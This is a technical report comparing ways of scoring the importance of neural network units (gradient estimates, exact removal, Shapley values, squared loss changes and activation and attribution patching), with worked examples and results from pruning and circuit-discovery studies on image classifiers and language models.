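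Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that figure divides the joint drop by the average drop from a single bloat. The ten networks had 35 bloats among their attention heads, an average of 3.5 each, so if the effects simply added up, the predicted drop would be about 11 points, a quarter of the joint drop. Ye's accuracy measure may also exaggerate the jump, because a sequence counted as correct only if every number was right. If errors were independent, a fall in accuracy per number from 97% to 90% would cut the share of correct ten-number sequences from 74% to 35%.

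In Ye's study, removing the two most extreme bloats together from each sorting network caused an average drop of 25.4 points, compared with 13.9 points for the two most extreme heroes. By this measure, single removals undervalue the bloats, whereas Ye concludes that the gradient overvalues them. The study also does not test the first-order estimate, because Ye's score does not multiply the gradient by the weights or activations.

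One remedy is to recompute the scores after each removal. In the example with two units, removing the first raises the importance of the second from 0.046 to 0.645, so a new ranking would protect it from removal. Mozer and Smolensky recomputed the scores this way, and also retrained the network after every removal. In one of their tasks, the network needed only two of its seven inputs, and either of two pairs was enough. Their procedure found one of these pairs in all 100 runs, while random removal would have succeeded 9.5% of the time. Rescoring a large network after every removal takes a lot of computation, and each score still reflects the removal of only one unit.

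### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a group's reward among the players. For a set $N$ of $n$ units, let $V(S)$ be the network's performance when only the units in the set $S$ are active. With the loss as the target, $V$ is minus the loss. The Shapley value of unit $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}} .$$

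This is the same as switching the units on one at a time, noting how much the performance improves when unit $i$ comes on, and averaging this improvement over all possible orders. The values add up to the total improvement from switching all the units on. A unit that never makes a difference gets zero, and two interchangeable units get equal values.

Suppose two units contribute 4 and 2 to the margin of 6. The larger unit lowers the loss by 0.675 if it is added first and by 0.124 if second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.400.

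| Score | Unit that supplies 4 | Unit that supplies 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order estimate | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| Exact removal, one at a time | 0.124 | 0.016 | 0.140 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.460 | 0.230 | 0.691 |
| Shapley value | 0.400 | 0.291 | 0.691 |

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both account for the whole 0.691, though they divide it differently. When two units supply 3 each, both methods give each unit 0.345, although removing one raises the loss by only 0.046. A third unit that nothing else can replace, with an importance of 0.1, would rank below both. Pruning by either method would therefore remove the third unit first, which would do more harm than removing one of the pair.

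In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) computed these values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They measured performance by accuracy and removed a filter by fixing its output at its average. Removing the ten filters with the highest values cut the accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 filters at random did not change it.

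The method also did better than conductance, the version of integrated gradients that follows the path of the input. To reduce the network to chance, Ghorbani and Zou had to remove 30 filters by Shapley value and about twice as many by conductance. On the class "carousel", removing the top ten filters by Shapley value lowered accuracy to 20%, while removing the top ten by conductance lowered it to 64%. With the top 20 removed, accuracy was 8% and 40%. However, the two methods also had different targets, since the Shapley values measured contributions to accuracy, which was also the test, while conductance measures contributions to the network's output on each image.

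A comparison with single removal is more informative, because both scores can use the same target. On four classes, removing the filters with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy on the class more effectively than removing those with the largest individual effects. This supports accounting for interactions, at least for finding the filters that a network depends on most. It does not show that Shapley values are better at finding the filters a network can do without, which is what pruning requires.

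An exact calculation would require $2^n$ versions of the network, so Ghorbani and Zou sampled random orders. They stopped working through an order once the network's performance fell below a threshold, and spent most of their samples on filters near the boundary of the top 100. On a smaller network with 2,976 filters, concentrating the samples cut the number needed from about 100,000 per filter to under 10,000 for most filters. Stopping early reduced the computation by roughly another factor of ten. They report that the total computation was then similar to that of conductance. But the procedure is designed to separate the top filters from the rest, not to rank the filters at the bottom, which are pruned first.

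Another difficulty with using the loss instead of accuracy is that the loss has no upper limit. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, so ignoring networks that have already stopped working has little effect on a unit's average. But the loss is already 6.9 for uniform guessing among 1,000 classes, and it can be much higher for a badly damaged network that is confidently wrong. Large changes in the loss of such networks could dominate the average, although they provide little information about the intact network.

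Combining an estimate with exact removal reduces the computation needed to prune by loss. One could score every unit by integrated gradients, then measure the loss with the lowest-scoring units actually removed. With 400 such candidates in the rover network, testing each one separately would take about 450,000 runs, instead of the 4.4 million needed to test every unit. Removing all 400 together would take only one more pass over the photographs, and would show whether they had been able to compensate for one another's removal.

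## What the sign of a score means

A unit that lowers the loss has a negative attribution to the loss but a positive importance. Suppose a network gives the right class a confidence of 0.4 without a unit and 0.8 with it. Adding the unit lowers the loss from 0.916 to 0.223. The unit's attribution to the loss is the loss with the unit minus the loss without it, 0.223 − 0.916 = −0.693. Its importance is the same difference with the sign reversed, +0.693.

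### Conventions in use

Published scores use both sign conventions, and some have no sign. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (Lu, Chu and colleagues, 2025) puts a gate on each attention head of models that reason about images and text, and computes the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to each gate. A negative gradient marks a supportive head, since amplifying the head slightly would lower the loss, and a positive gradient marks a harmful one. The paper ranks heads by the absolute value of the gradient, following *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019), which averages the absolute gradient over many examples. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) squares the change in loss instead.

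The next table gives these scores for the example unit, which adds 1.792 to the margin between the two logits. In the network's current state, the loss falls by 0.2 per point of margin, so the gate gradient is −0.358. For the Shapley values, this unit is the only one that can be on or off.

| Score | Value for the example unit | Sign for a useful unit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss without the unit minus loss with it | +0.693 | Positive |
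| Attribution to the loss | −0.693 | Negative |
| Minus the attribution to the loss | +0.693 | Positive |
| Gate gradient of the loss | −0.358 | Negative |
| Shapley value of accuracy | +1 | Positive |
| Shapley value of the loss | −0.693 | Negative |
| Combined effect on accuracy and loss | +2.05 | Positive |
| Absolute gate gradient | 0.358 | None |
| Squared change in loss | 0.480 | None |

The combined score is the one that Oikarinen and Weng use for image classifiers. For unit $k$ on one image it is

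$$I_k = \frac{\Delta\mathrm{Acc}_k - \Delta L_k}{2},$$

where both changes are the value with the unit minus the value without it, divided by the network's total over the data set. The minus sign makes a fall in the loss count in the unit's favour. If the example image were the whole data set, and leaving out the calibration step, the accuracy term would be 1 and the loss term 3.11. The loss term is larger because its divisor, the network's total loss, is small. The lower a network's loss, the more this score depends on the loss and the less on accuracy.

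The most useful units get the lowest scores under the raw gate gradient or a Shapley value of the loss, so anyone who prunes the lowest-scoring units first must reverse the sign.

### Averaging before or after dropping the sign

Whether a method averages scores over the examples in a data set before or after taking absolute values can decide which unit it removes. Here are three units with their exact importance on two images.

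| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Removed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance on image 1 | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.3 | |
| Importance on image 2 | −0.5 | +0.1 | −0.3 | |
| Signed average | 0 | +0.1 | −0.3 | C |
| Absolute value of the average | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | A |
| Average of the absolute values | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | B |

Removing C lowers the average loss by 0.3, removing A leaves it unchanged, and removing B raises it. The signed average therefore ranks the units correctly if we remove only one and care only about the average loss, but it hides A's large effect on both images. The absolute value of the average also hides this, and it makes the harmful unit C look the most important. The average of the absolute values shows that A matters, but pruning the lowest-scoring unit would then remove B, the only unit that helps on average.

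Michel and colleagues call the absolute value crucial because, without it, strong positive and negative contributions from different examples would cancel. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025), which bases a method for pruning attention heads on the same score, adds that the scores of the removed heads sum to an upper limit on the first-order rise in loss. This limit can be much higher than the actual rise. For unit A it would be 0.5, although the average loss would not change. Absolute values suit someone who wants the pruned network to behave like the original on every input, including those where the original is wrong.

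Signs also affect how to read a share of a unit's effect. Oikarinen and Weng found that the 10% of images that activate a filter most account for about 31% of its effect, a total that adds help and harm together. If a unit's importance summed to +3 on its most activating images, and to +4 and −3 on two other groups, the first group would account for 30% of the absolute effect but 75% of the net benefit.

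Squaring also removes the sign, and it gives more weight to large effects on a few examples. If one unit scores 1 on one image in 100 and 0 on the rest, and another scores 0.05 on every image, the first has a lower average absolute score (0.01 against 0.05) but a higher average squared score (0.01 against 0.0025).

Cancellation can happen at other levels too. Molchanov and colleagues, in their 2016 method, averaged a filter's first-order score over all positions in its map before taking the absolute value, and only then averaged over images. A filter that helps at one position and harms at another can therefore score zero. The 2019 method averages gradients over a batch of images, squares the result, and averages over batches. If a unit's first-order scores have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across images, and batches contain $B$ images drawn at random, the expected score is

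$$\mu^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{B}.$$

The batch size can change the ranking. If the numbers in the table above were first-order scores, A would get 0.25 with batches of one image, well above C's 0.09. With batches of 256, the size used for ImageNet, A would get about 0.001, below the other two.

### Why signed gradient scores fail on training data

The previous section showed that first-order scores average to zero at a minimum of the training loss, because closing a gate slightly is the same as shrinking the unit's outgoing weights. For a ReLU unit, the same is true of its incoming weights. Let the unit compute

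$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_v w_v x_v + b\Big),$$

where the $x_v$ are its inputs and $b$ is its bias, a constant that the network learns. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $\alpha$, multiplying the output by $\alpha$ has the same effect as multiplying the bias and all the incoming weights by $\alpha$. The chain rule then gives

$$\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha}\right|_{\alpha=1} = \sum_v w_v\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_v} + b\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}.$$

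At a minimum every derivative on the right is zero, so the gate gradient is zero for every unit.

*RANP* (Xu, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2021) proves this identity for any activation function that scales in the same way. The proof leaves out the bias, so the identity is exact only where the bias is zero. *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (2020) includes the bias and proves that the sum over incoming parameters equals the sum over outgoing ones, which connects the two derivations. Xu and colleagues prune before training, when the gradients have not yet vanished. They still have to choose whether to take absolute values before or after summing, this time over a neuron's weights. If two weights contribute +0.5 and −0.5, taking absolute values before summing gives 1, while taking the absolute value afterward gives 0.

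Most networks train with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and then the scores do not vanish. Suppose training minimises $L + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big(\sum_v w_v^2 + b^2 + \dots\big)$, where the dots stand for the network's other parameters. At the minimum, the slope of the loss has to balance the slope of the penalty, so $\partial L/\partial w_v = -\lambda w_v$, and likewise for the bias. Substituting these into the identity gives the unit's first-order importance:

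$$-\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha}\right|_{\alpha=1} = \lambda\Big(\sum_v w_v^2 + b^2\Big).$$

Every unit gets a positive score, and units are ranked by the size of their weights, so the method amounts to pruning by weight magnitude even though it appears to use the loss. For example, with $\lambda = 0.0001$, a unit whose squared weights sum to 4 gets a score of 0.0004, regardless of how much removing it would affect the network.

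Dropping the sign of each example's score before averaging avoids this, because the scores still vary between examples when their average is zero. In 2016 Molchanov and colleagues used this argument to justify their method. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average absolute score is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8\sigma$. They describe it as proportional to the variance, but their formula contains the standard deviation, which gives the same ranking. On the training data of a fully trained network, an absolute or squared first-order score thus measures how much a unit's effect varies from example to example, which may correlate with the unit's importance but is not the same quantity.

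### The squared change in loss

The 2019 method responded to Optimal Brain Damage, which assumes that a trained network has reached a minimum and that every deletion therefore raises the loss. Molchanov and colleagues argue that this is wrong for deep networks. Training uses small random batches and limited data, and it can stop near a saddle point, where the loss still curves downwards in some directions. Removing some neurons therefore lowers the loss. Molchanov and colleagues define a neuron's importance as the squared change in loss when it is removed, and estimate it by the squared gate gradient.

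This argument is a good reason to let scores have either sign, but not to make very harmful neurons among the last to be removed, as squaring does. The evidence for doing that comes from a comparison on ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Optimal Brain Damage had a rank correlation of 0.901 with exact removal across all layers, close to the 0.924 of the squared first-order score, but it pruned the network badly. Molchanov and colleagues had squared the Optimal Brain Damage scores to compute the correlation but used the signed scores to prune. They conclude that removing the filters with negative scores destabilised the network.

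The comparison doesn't show whether harmful filters should be kept. Optimal Brain Damage leaves out part of the change in loss, so it may give a negative score to a filter whose removal would raise the loss. Squaring the scores before computing the correlation hides these sign errors. On LeNet3, a much smaller network, signed Optimal Brain Damage pruned about as well as exact removal.

Molchanov and colleagues measured the exact importance of filters in three networks trained on ImageNet by removing the filters one at a time and computing the loss on a few thousand images. The table gives rank correlations with this measure.

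| Network | Squared first-order score, within layers | Squared first-order score, across layers | Weight magnitude, across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.870 | 0.965 | 0.587 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.849 | 0.932 | 0.300 |
| VGG11 | 0.974 | 0.999 | 0.812 |

The paper's main result, a correlation of more than 93%, is for rankings across layers. It is high, but it reflects the size of the change in loss and not its direction, because the definition of importance also squares the exact change.

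In ResNet-18, the correlation for the first convolution in each block was 0.955 with the gate after the next batch normalisation layer, but 0.275 with the gate before it. The low correlation is probably due to batch normalisation dividing each filter's output by that output's spread over the batch. If a gate before that layer doubles the output, the division halves it again, so the gradient at the gate is close to zero whatever the filter contributes.

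Molchanov and colleagues pruned 100 neurons after every 30 batches while they continued to train the network. This removed 40% of ResNet-101's computation and 30% of its parameters, and its error on ImageNet rose only from 22.63% to 22.65%, a strong result for 2019. With heavier pruning, the error was 24.05% at 2.85 billion operations per image, compared with 24.73% at 4.47 billion for an earlier method. The extra training explains some of this performance. A lightly pruned ResNet-50 had a lower error than the original, 23.57% against 23.82%, which could come from removing harmful filters or simply from training for longer.

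### Do units with negative scores do harm?

A unit can have a negative first-order score even when removing it would raise the loss. Suppose that one unit supplies the whole margin of 3 between two logits, and that the margin favours the right class on 90% of images and the wrong class on the rest. Removing the unit raises the average loss from 0.349 to 0.693, so its importance is +0.345, but its first-order score is −0.158. The score has the wrong sign because the gradient only describes the effect of a small change. Slightly reducing the unit's contribution would lower the loss, since the network is overconfident: a margin of 3 means a confidence of 95%, but the network is right on only 90% of images.

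Exact removal avoids this problem, but its negative scores have a narrow range. The loss cannot fall below zero, so no unit can score below minus the network's current loss. If a network has a loss of 0.01 on its training images, every negative score on those images lies between −0.01 and 0, while a useful unit can score far above +0.01. Units that look harmful are then hard to tell apart from units that do nothing.

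Sampling noise can easily produce scores of this size. Suppose that none of the 4,224 filters in the image classifier VGG-16 changes the average loss, but that the effect of each varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the scores were averaged over 1,000 images, the lowest would be about −0.01 by chance. Scoring the apparently harmful filters again on new images would reveal the mistake, because their average score would be about zero.

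Noise does not explain every improvement from removing a component. Michel and colleagues removed each of 96 attention heads in turn from the encoder of an English–French translation model and measured BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a reference. Eight removals changed the score significantly, and four of these improved it. At the 1% threshold they used, chance would produce about one significant change among 96, as likely a loss as a gain. The harm these four heads did was small, since the largest improvement was 0.24 points on a score of 36.05.

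Overfitting to the scoring data is another possible cause, since a head may harm translations of one set of news articles and help elsewhere. Michel and colleagues repeated the removals on a second, quite different test set, and did the same for BERT, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In both models, the effects on the two test sets had a correlation above 0.5. The effects of single heads therefore partly carry over to new data, although the correlation covers useful heads as well as harmful ones.

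Interactions between units are a more serious problem. Suppose three units each contribute 1 to the margin of 3 in the example above. Removing any one of them lowers the loss from 0.349 to 0.327, so each has an importance of −0.022 and looks harmful. But removing two raises the loss to 0.413, and removing all three raises it to 0.693. Each unit's negative score is correct only while the other two units are present.

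The translation model shows the same pattern. Of the 96 single removals, 71 raised the BLEU score at least slightly. In the encoder's second layer, 15 of the 16 single removals raised it, by a total of 1.12 points, and the other had no effect. If these effects were additive, keeping any one head and removing the rest would gain at least 0.9 points. But keeping only the best single head left the score 0.16 points lower than keeping all 16. Lu and colleagues, who amplify selected heads to reduce errors, leave the other heads alone because they assume that these are not harmful on average. The single removals in this layer seem to contradict that assumption, but the result of removing 15 heads together is compatible with it.

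Michel and colleagues also pruned heads from the whole model in two orders, one by average absolute gradient and the other by the signed change in score after removing each head alone. The absolute gradient gave better results. Interactions between heads are a more likely reason than overfitting. Overfitting cannot explain the result in the translation model, because they measured the signed changes on the same test set they used to judge the pruning, while the gradients came from other data. The difference in target could also matter, since the gradient order uses the loss and the signed order uses BLEU.

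Interactions may also explain why Molchanov and colleagues preserved more accuracy with absolute changes in loss than with signed ones in the 2016 experiment described at the start. Pruning by signed change starts with filters that noticeably affect the loss, and those effects can change once other filters are removed, whereas pruning by absolute change starts with filters that have almost no effect.

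Even an accurate sign may help little when the network is retrained after pruning. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) compared training loss straight after pruning with test performance after retraining, in networks ranging from a tiny digit classifier to a model with 3.1 billion parameters. From networks trained on CIFAR upwards, a low loss straight after pruning was no longer a valid guide to performance after retraining.

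### Prominent neurons that lower accuracy

In *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) made language models more accurate by removing neurons that strongly support the model's top answer, right or wrong, rather than neurons with negative importance for the loss. They hypothesized that some of these neurons rely on shortcuts, patterns that correlate with the right answer in one data set but not in another.

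For about ten questions from a task, they scaled each neuron's weights up from zero and used integrated gradients to attribute the highest logit to the neurons. They then removed the neurons in a single layer that had the highest average attribution. To choose the layer and the share of neurons, they tried shares from 5% to 40% in every layer and kept the setting with the best accuracy. This search requires labels, although the attribution doesn't. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four of the six tasks.

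| Task | Test questions | Original accuracy | Random neurons removed | Prominent neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 3,270 | 75.19% | 75.19% | 82.35% |
| SST2 (positive or negative sentiment) | 872 | 88.87% | 88.90% | 92.14% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 14,000 | 63.54% | 63.54% | 66.78% |
| Balanced COPA (cause and effect) | 500 | 88.80% | 88.80% | 95.20% |

Sampling noise cannot account for the gain on BoolQ, where the margin of error is about 1.5 points. The choice of questions also made little difference. Across five runs, each with a different set of ten questions, accuracy averaged 82.93%, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points.

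Overfitting is harder to assess because many settings must tie. The search covers 256 settings in a model with 32 layers, but ten questions allow only 11 levels of accuracy. Still, the gains also appear on separate test questions, where overfitting to the ten questions would not have helped. For Llama-2-7B on SST2, the chosen setting cut the error from 20% to zero on the ten questions and from 11.13% to 6.46% on the test set.

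However, the account of the search is incomplete. Ali and colleagues also tried using only questions that the model already answered correctly, and BoolQ accuracy rose further, to 85.25%. With only questions it had answered wrongly, accuracy was 79.81%. The model's original accuracy on the correctly answered questions was 100% by definition. No setting could improve it, so accuracy on those questions could not have guided the search towards better settings. The method section mentions a separate validation set, but an appendix describes a single set used for both purposes.

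When the model answers a question correctly, a neuron that raises the top logit supports the right answer, so its importance for the loss is positive unless it raises the other logits as much. Raising the top logit counts as harm on questions the model gets wrong, but removing neurons chosen on those questions improved accuracy less than removing neurons chosen on correctly answered ones. A ranking by loss would therefore probably have kept many of the neurons whose removal helped.

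Interactions between neurons could reconcile the two. On BoolQ, removing anywhere from 10% to 35% of a layer, or about 1,400 to 5,000 neurons at once in this model, gave an accuracy above 80%. This shows that a large group of neurons did harm on the task, but not that any single neuron in the group did. The harm also need not come from shortcuts in reasoning. If a model answers "yes" too often, removing a group that favours "yes" will raise its accuracy even if it understands the questions no better. Measuring accuracy separately on questions whose correct answer is "yes" or "no" would test this explanation.

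The random control is weaker than it looks, because removing random neurons barely changed accuracy. It rules out only the possibility that removing arbitrary neurons would help. A stricter control would remove other neurons that change the model's outputs just as much, to test whether the gain depends on choosing neurons that support the top answer.

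## Loss-based importance in language models

A language model predicts the next token at every position in a text, so it has a loss at every position. Scoring a unit by loss therefore means choosing a set $T$ of positions $t$ and averaging over it:

$$L_T = -\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is the text before it. Training usually includes every position. Interpretability studies often look only at the position where the model has to give an answer, and many of them replace the loss there with another target.

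### One prompt, several targets

A common test prompt is "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". On prompts of this kind, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports that the right name's logit exceeds the other name's by about 3.5 on average, which makes the right name about 33 times as likely as the other.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits of 3.5 for "Mary", 0 for "John" and 2 for "the". The probability of "Mary" is then 0.798. The table gives scores for four invented units, computed by exact removal. The last column is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the post-removal output from the original output.

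| Unit | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" | Probability of "Mary" | Loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names unit (both names +2) | +2 | 0 | +0.425 | +0.760 | 0.404 |
| John unit (John −3) | 0 | +3 | +0.251 | +0.378 | 0.306 |
| Mary unit (Mary +1) | +1 | +1 | +0.206 | +0.298 | 0.096 |
| Harmful unit (Mary −1) | −1 | −1 | −0.117 | −0.137 | 0.065 |

The names unit ranks first by loss but third by logit difference, because it raises the logits of both names equally. Without it, the model's top prediction would be "the". The John unit ranks first by logit difference and third by the logit of "Mary" alone. Ranking by probability gives the same order as ranking by loss, as it always does for exact removal on a single example. KL divergence has no sign, so it barely separates the Mary unit from the harmful one.

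Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when targets give conflicting results. They object that the log-probability, which is minus the loss, hardly changes once the right answer is near certain, and that it does not show whether a unit raised the right answer's logit or lowered those of its rivals. These are good reasons to use the logit difference for explaining how a model chooses between two names. The loss is better for preserving the model's predictions, and it ranks the names unit first.

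### Comparing targets by patching

Most comparisons of these targets use activation patching. A researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one, which might replace the second "John" with "Mary" so that the right answer becomes "John". They then copy one component's activations from the clean run into the corrupted run and measure how far the target moves back towards its clean value.

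Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched the attention heads of GPT-2 Small one at a time on 500 prompts of this kind. Earlier research had found two heads that work against the right name. Zhang and Nanda detected both with the logit difference and the KL divergence, but only one with probability. In the corrupted run, the original name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. The threshold for flagging a harmful head was a fall of 0.027, and the missed head lowered the probability by 0.022. When they corrupted the prompt with three unrelated names, the probability started at 0.0005, and they detected both heads with the logit difference but neither with probability.

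Probability cannot fall below zero, but the loss, which Zhang and Nanda did not test, keeps rising as the probability approaches zero. On a single prompt, a fall in probability from 0.030 to 0.008 raises the loss by about 1.3, as does a fall from 0.80 to 0.21.

The choice of target can also change where a behaviour seems to take place. Zhang and Nanda patched the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", corrupting the prompt by replacing the landmark with another. The effects at the last token of the landmark's name were 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. The probability result suggests that the model retrieves the fact mainly at the last token, but the logit-difference result gives little support for that.

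Heimersheim and Nanda point out a weakness of the logit difference. On a corrupted prompt, the model favours the wrong name, so any patch that damages the model and flattens its output will raise the logit difference. If the difference is −3.5 on the corrupted prompt and +3.5 on the clean one, a patch that makes every token equally likely appears to restore half of the behaviour. The damage would show up in the loss. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, uniform guessing gives a loss of 10.8, while assigning the right name a probability of 0.03 gives a loss of only 3.5.

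In patching, the KL divergence compares the patched output with the clean one. A patch can move the output towards the clean output or away from it, so its effect can have either sign, but that sign is relative to the model's own answer rather than the correct one. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that KL treats every shift of probability as equally bad. A search based on it can therefore leave out components that matter because they work against the right answer.

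Each of these targets also tends to do better on tests that use the same target. Researchers judge a circuit, a small set of components meant to reproduce a behaviour, by its faithfulness. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes this as a comparison between the circuit and the whole model of how much a chosen metric changes from corrupted to clean inputs, with 1 as the best value. The metric may be a difference in probabilities, a difference in logits or the KL divergence. One advantage of KL as a target, according to *Beyond Patching*, is that studies usually judge circuits by KL too. Using KL is therefore a sensible way to do well on such a test, but a good result cannot show that KL finds the components that matter most for accuracy or loss.

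### Attribution patching

Patching every component separately takes one run each. Attribution patching replaces these runs with a gradient. If $f$ is the target and $a$ is a component's activation, the estimated effect of the patch is

$$\Delta \approx \nabla_a f(x_{\text{corrupted}})\cdot\big(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}\big).$$

This is the first-order estimate from earlier sections, except that it takes the gradient in the corrupted run and estimates the effect of moving each activation to its clean value instead of to zero. Estimating the effect for every component takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Using the corrupted run matters for the KL divergence, because its gradient is zero at the model's original output. The corrupted run's output is different, so the gradient there is usually not zero.

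*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applied the estimate to the connections between components and found known circuits better than a search based on real patching did. Finding a circuit requires only a rough separation of important connections from the rest, and the paper concludes that the better results did not come from very accurate estimates.

Later results are mixed. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) compares the estimate with real patching for the attention heads of several models. The Kendall rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, ranged from 0.35 in Pythia-410M to 0.72 in Gemma-2-2B. On the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2, one head ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by the estimate, which was too small by a factor of 4.4. A second-order correction raised the head to 12th and recovered all of the top 20 heads from real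 patching, compared with 19 for the plain estimate. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of errors in closing brackets, reports that its experiments used real patching because estimates of this kind did not yield reasonably faithful circuits in early trials.

Many researchers blamed layer normalisation for errors in attribution patching. This step divides the model's internal state by its spread, so each component's effect depends on all the others. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) by replacing the spread with a constant throughout GPT-2 and fine-tuning the model. Attribution patching was no more accurate afterwards, so other nonlinear parts of the network are more likely to cause the errors.

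The other remedy is to follow a path of gradients, and the result then depends on the number of steps. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) scales an adapter, a set of weights added to a trained model, and attributes the resulting KL divergence, averaged over positions relevant to the output. The study's main measure, a difference in similarity between attributions, was 0.06 with one step, 0.10 with three, 0.31 with four and 0.26 with seven.

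### Scoring answers or reasoning

The choice of positions matters most when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Mishra scored attention heads in four models by how much replacing a head's output with its average raised the loss. This follows the definition of importance used throughout this report, with three choices of $T$: the final answer tokens, the reasoning tokens, and the answer tokens with the reasoning deleted from the text.

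The models solved school mathematics problems from the standard GSM8K benchmark. Two were ordinary instruction-following models, and two had learned to reason from a larger model's output (distillation). For each model, Mishra removed enough heads by the reasoning-based ranking to halve its accuracy, then removed the same number by the answer-based ranking. The last column gives the difference in accuracy between the two removals, with 95% intervals.

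| Model | Answer loss, reasoning in view | Rise in answer loss without reasoning | Heads removed | Advantage of scoring reasoning, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.00065 | 1.65 | 40 of 336 | +27.6 (18.8 to 37.3) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.00020 | 1.54 | 44 of 336 | +32.2 (26.4 to 38.6) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.00009 | 1.46 | 118 of 784 | −1.1 (−18.6 to 21.2) |
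| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.00362 | 1.24 | 118 of 784 | +20.5 (−7.4 to 38.4) |

When the reasoning is in context, the answer tokens have almost no loss, because the reasoning usually ends by stating the answer and the model only has to copy it. That leaves little loss to attribute to the heads. In the two distilled models, a single head held at least 96% of the total importance. The same head ranked first when Mishra scored heads on the reasoning tokens, so scoring on the answer tokens identified the most important head but did not rank the others usefully.

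The advantage in the 1.5B models is large and appeared in all five repetitions, each with a new sample of 128 solved problems for scoring. The 7B results are inconclusive. They come from three repetitions, and in the distilled model the differences were −7.2, +22.8 and −18.8 points.

The third choice of $T$ casts doubt on Mishra's explanation that the answer tokens fail because their loss is tiny. With the reasoning deleted, the answer tokens have substantial loss, yet ranking by them did just as badly. Scoring the reasoning was better by 27.6 points in the distilled 1.5B model and by 35.9 in the other. The more likely problem is that answer tokens do not test the model's reasoning, whatever their loss. The reasoning also contains many more tokens than the answer, which makes its scores less noisy. Scoring a random sample of reasoning tokens, equal in number to the answer tokens, would show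 how much of the advantage comes from the extra data.

Mishra also warns that the loss can fail to reflect damage to accuracy. Loss and accuracy agreed in the distilled 1.5B model, where pruning by answer tokens left the loss on the reasoning 3.18 higher than pruning by reasoning tokens did. In both 7B models, pruning by answer tokens left that loss slightly lower, by 0.20 and 0.35. Mishra describes this as a conflict with accuracy at 7B, but only the instruction-following model shows one, and its accuracy difference is uncertain. The lower losses are still surprising, because the ranking built from the loss on reasoning did not preserve that loss best. Mishra scored heads one at a time, so interactions among the 118 removed heads could explain this.

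*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a related problem with the KL divergence. After reinforcement learning made a model almost certain of its answers, large KL scores partly reflected the instability of comparing two sharply peaked distributions. Gradient scores varied more smoothly.

Mishra's paper is a single-author preprint about small models and one kind of task. It reports that the two closest pruning methods avoid using answer tokens, and it does not claim that existing methods use them.

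### Single neurons and groups of neurons

Mishra also scored the 250,880 feed-forward neurons of the distilled 1.5B model. Removing one typically changed the loss on the reasoning by 0.000024, less than the 0.0001 that rounding errors alone could cause. The next table gives the rank correlation between scores from two halves of the data, for single neurons and for groups of neurons.

| Neurons removed together | Rank correlation between halves |
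|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

Single-neuron scores did not predict the effects of removing groups either. For 50 groups of 100 neurons each, Mishra compared the change in loss from removing the whole group with the sum of the changes from removing each neuron separately. All 50 sums were negative, which predicts that removing any of the groups would lower the loss, but removing the group raised the loss in 45 cases.

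Mishra calls this cancellation, which is puzzling because positive and negative effects that cancelled within a group should leave sums on both sides of zero, as would random measurement noise. All 50 sums were negative, which suggests a systematic cause. One possible cause is a small measurement bias, magnified by adding up 100 tiny values. Another is a real interaction like the one in the previous section, where removing any one of three units lowered the loss slightly but removing all three raised it.

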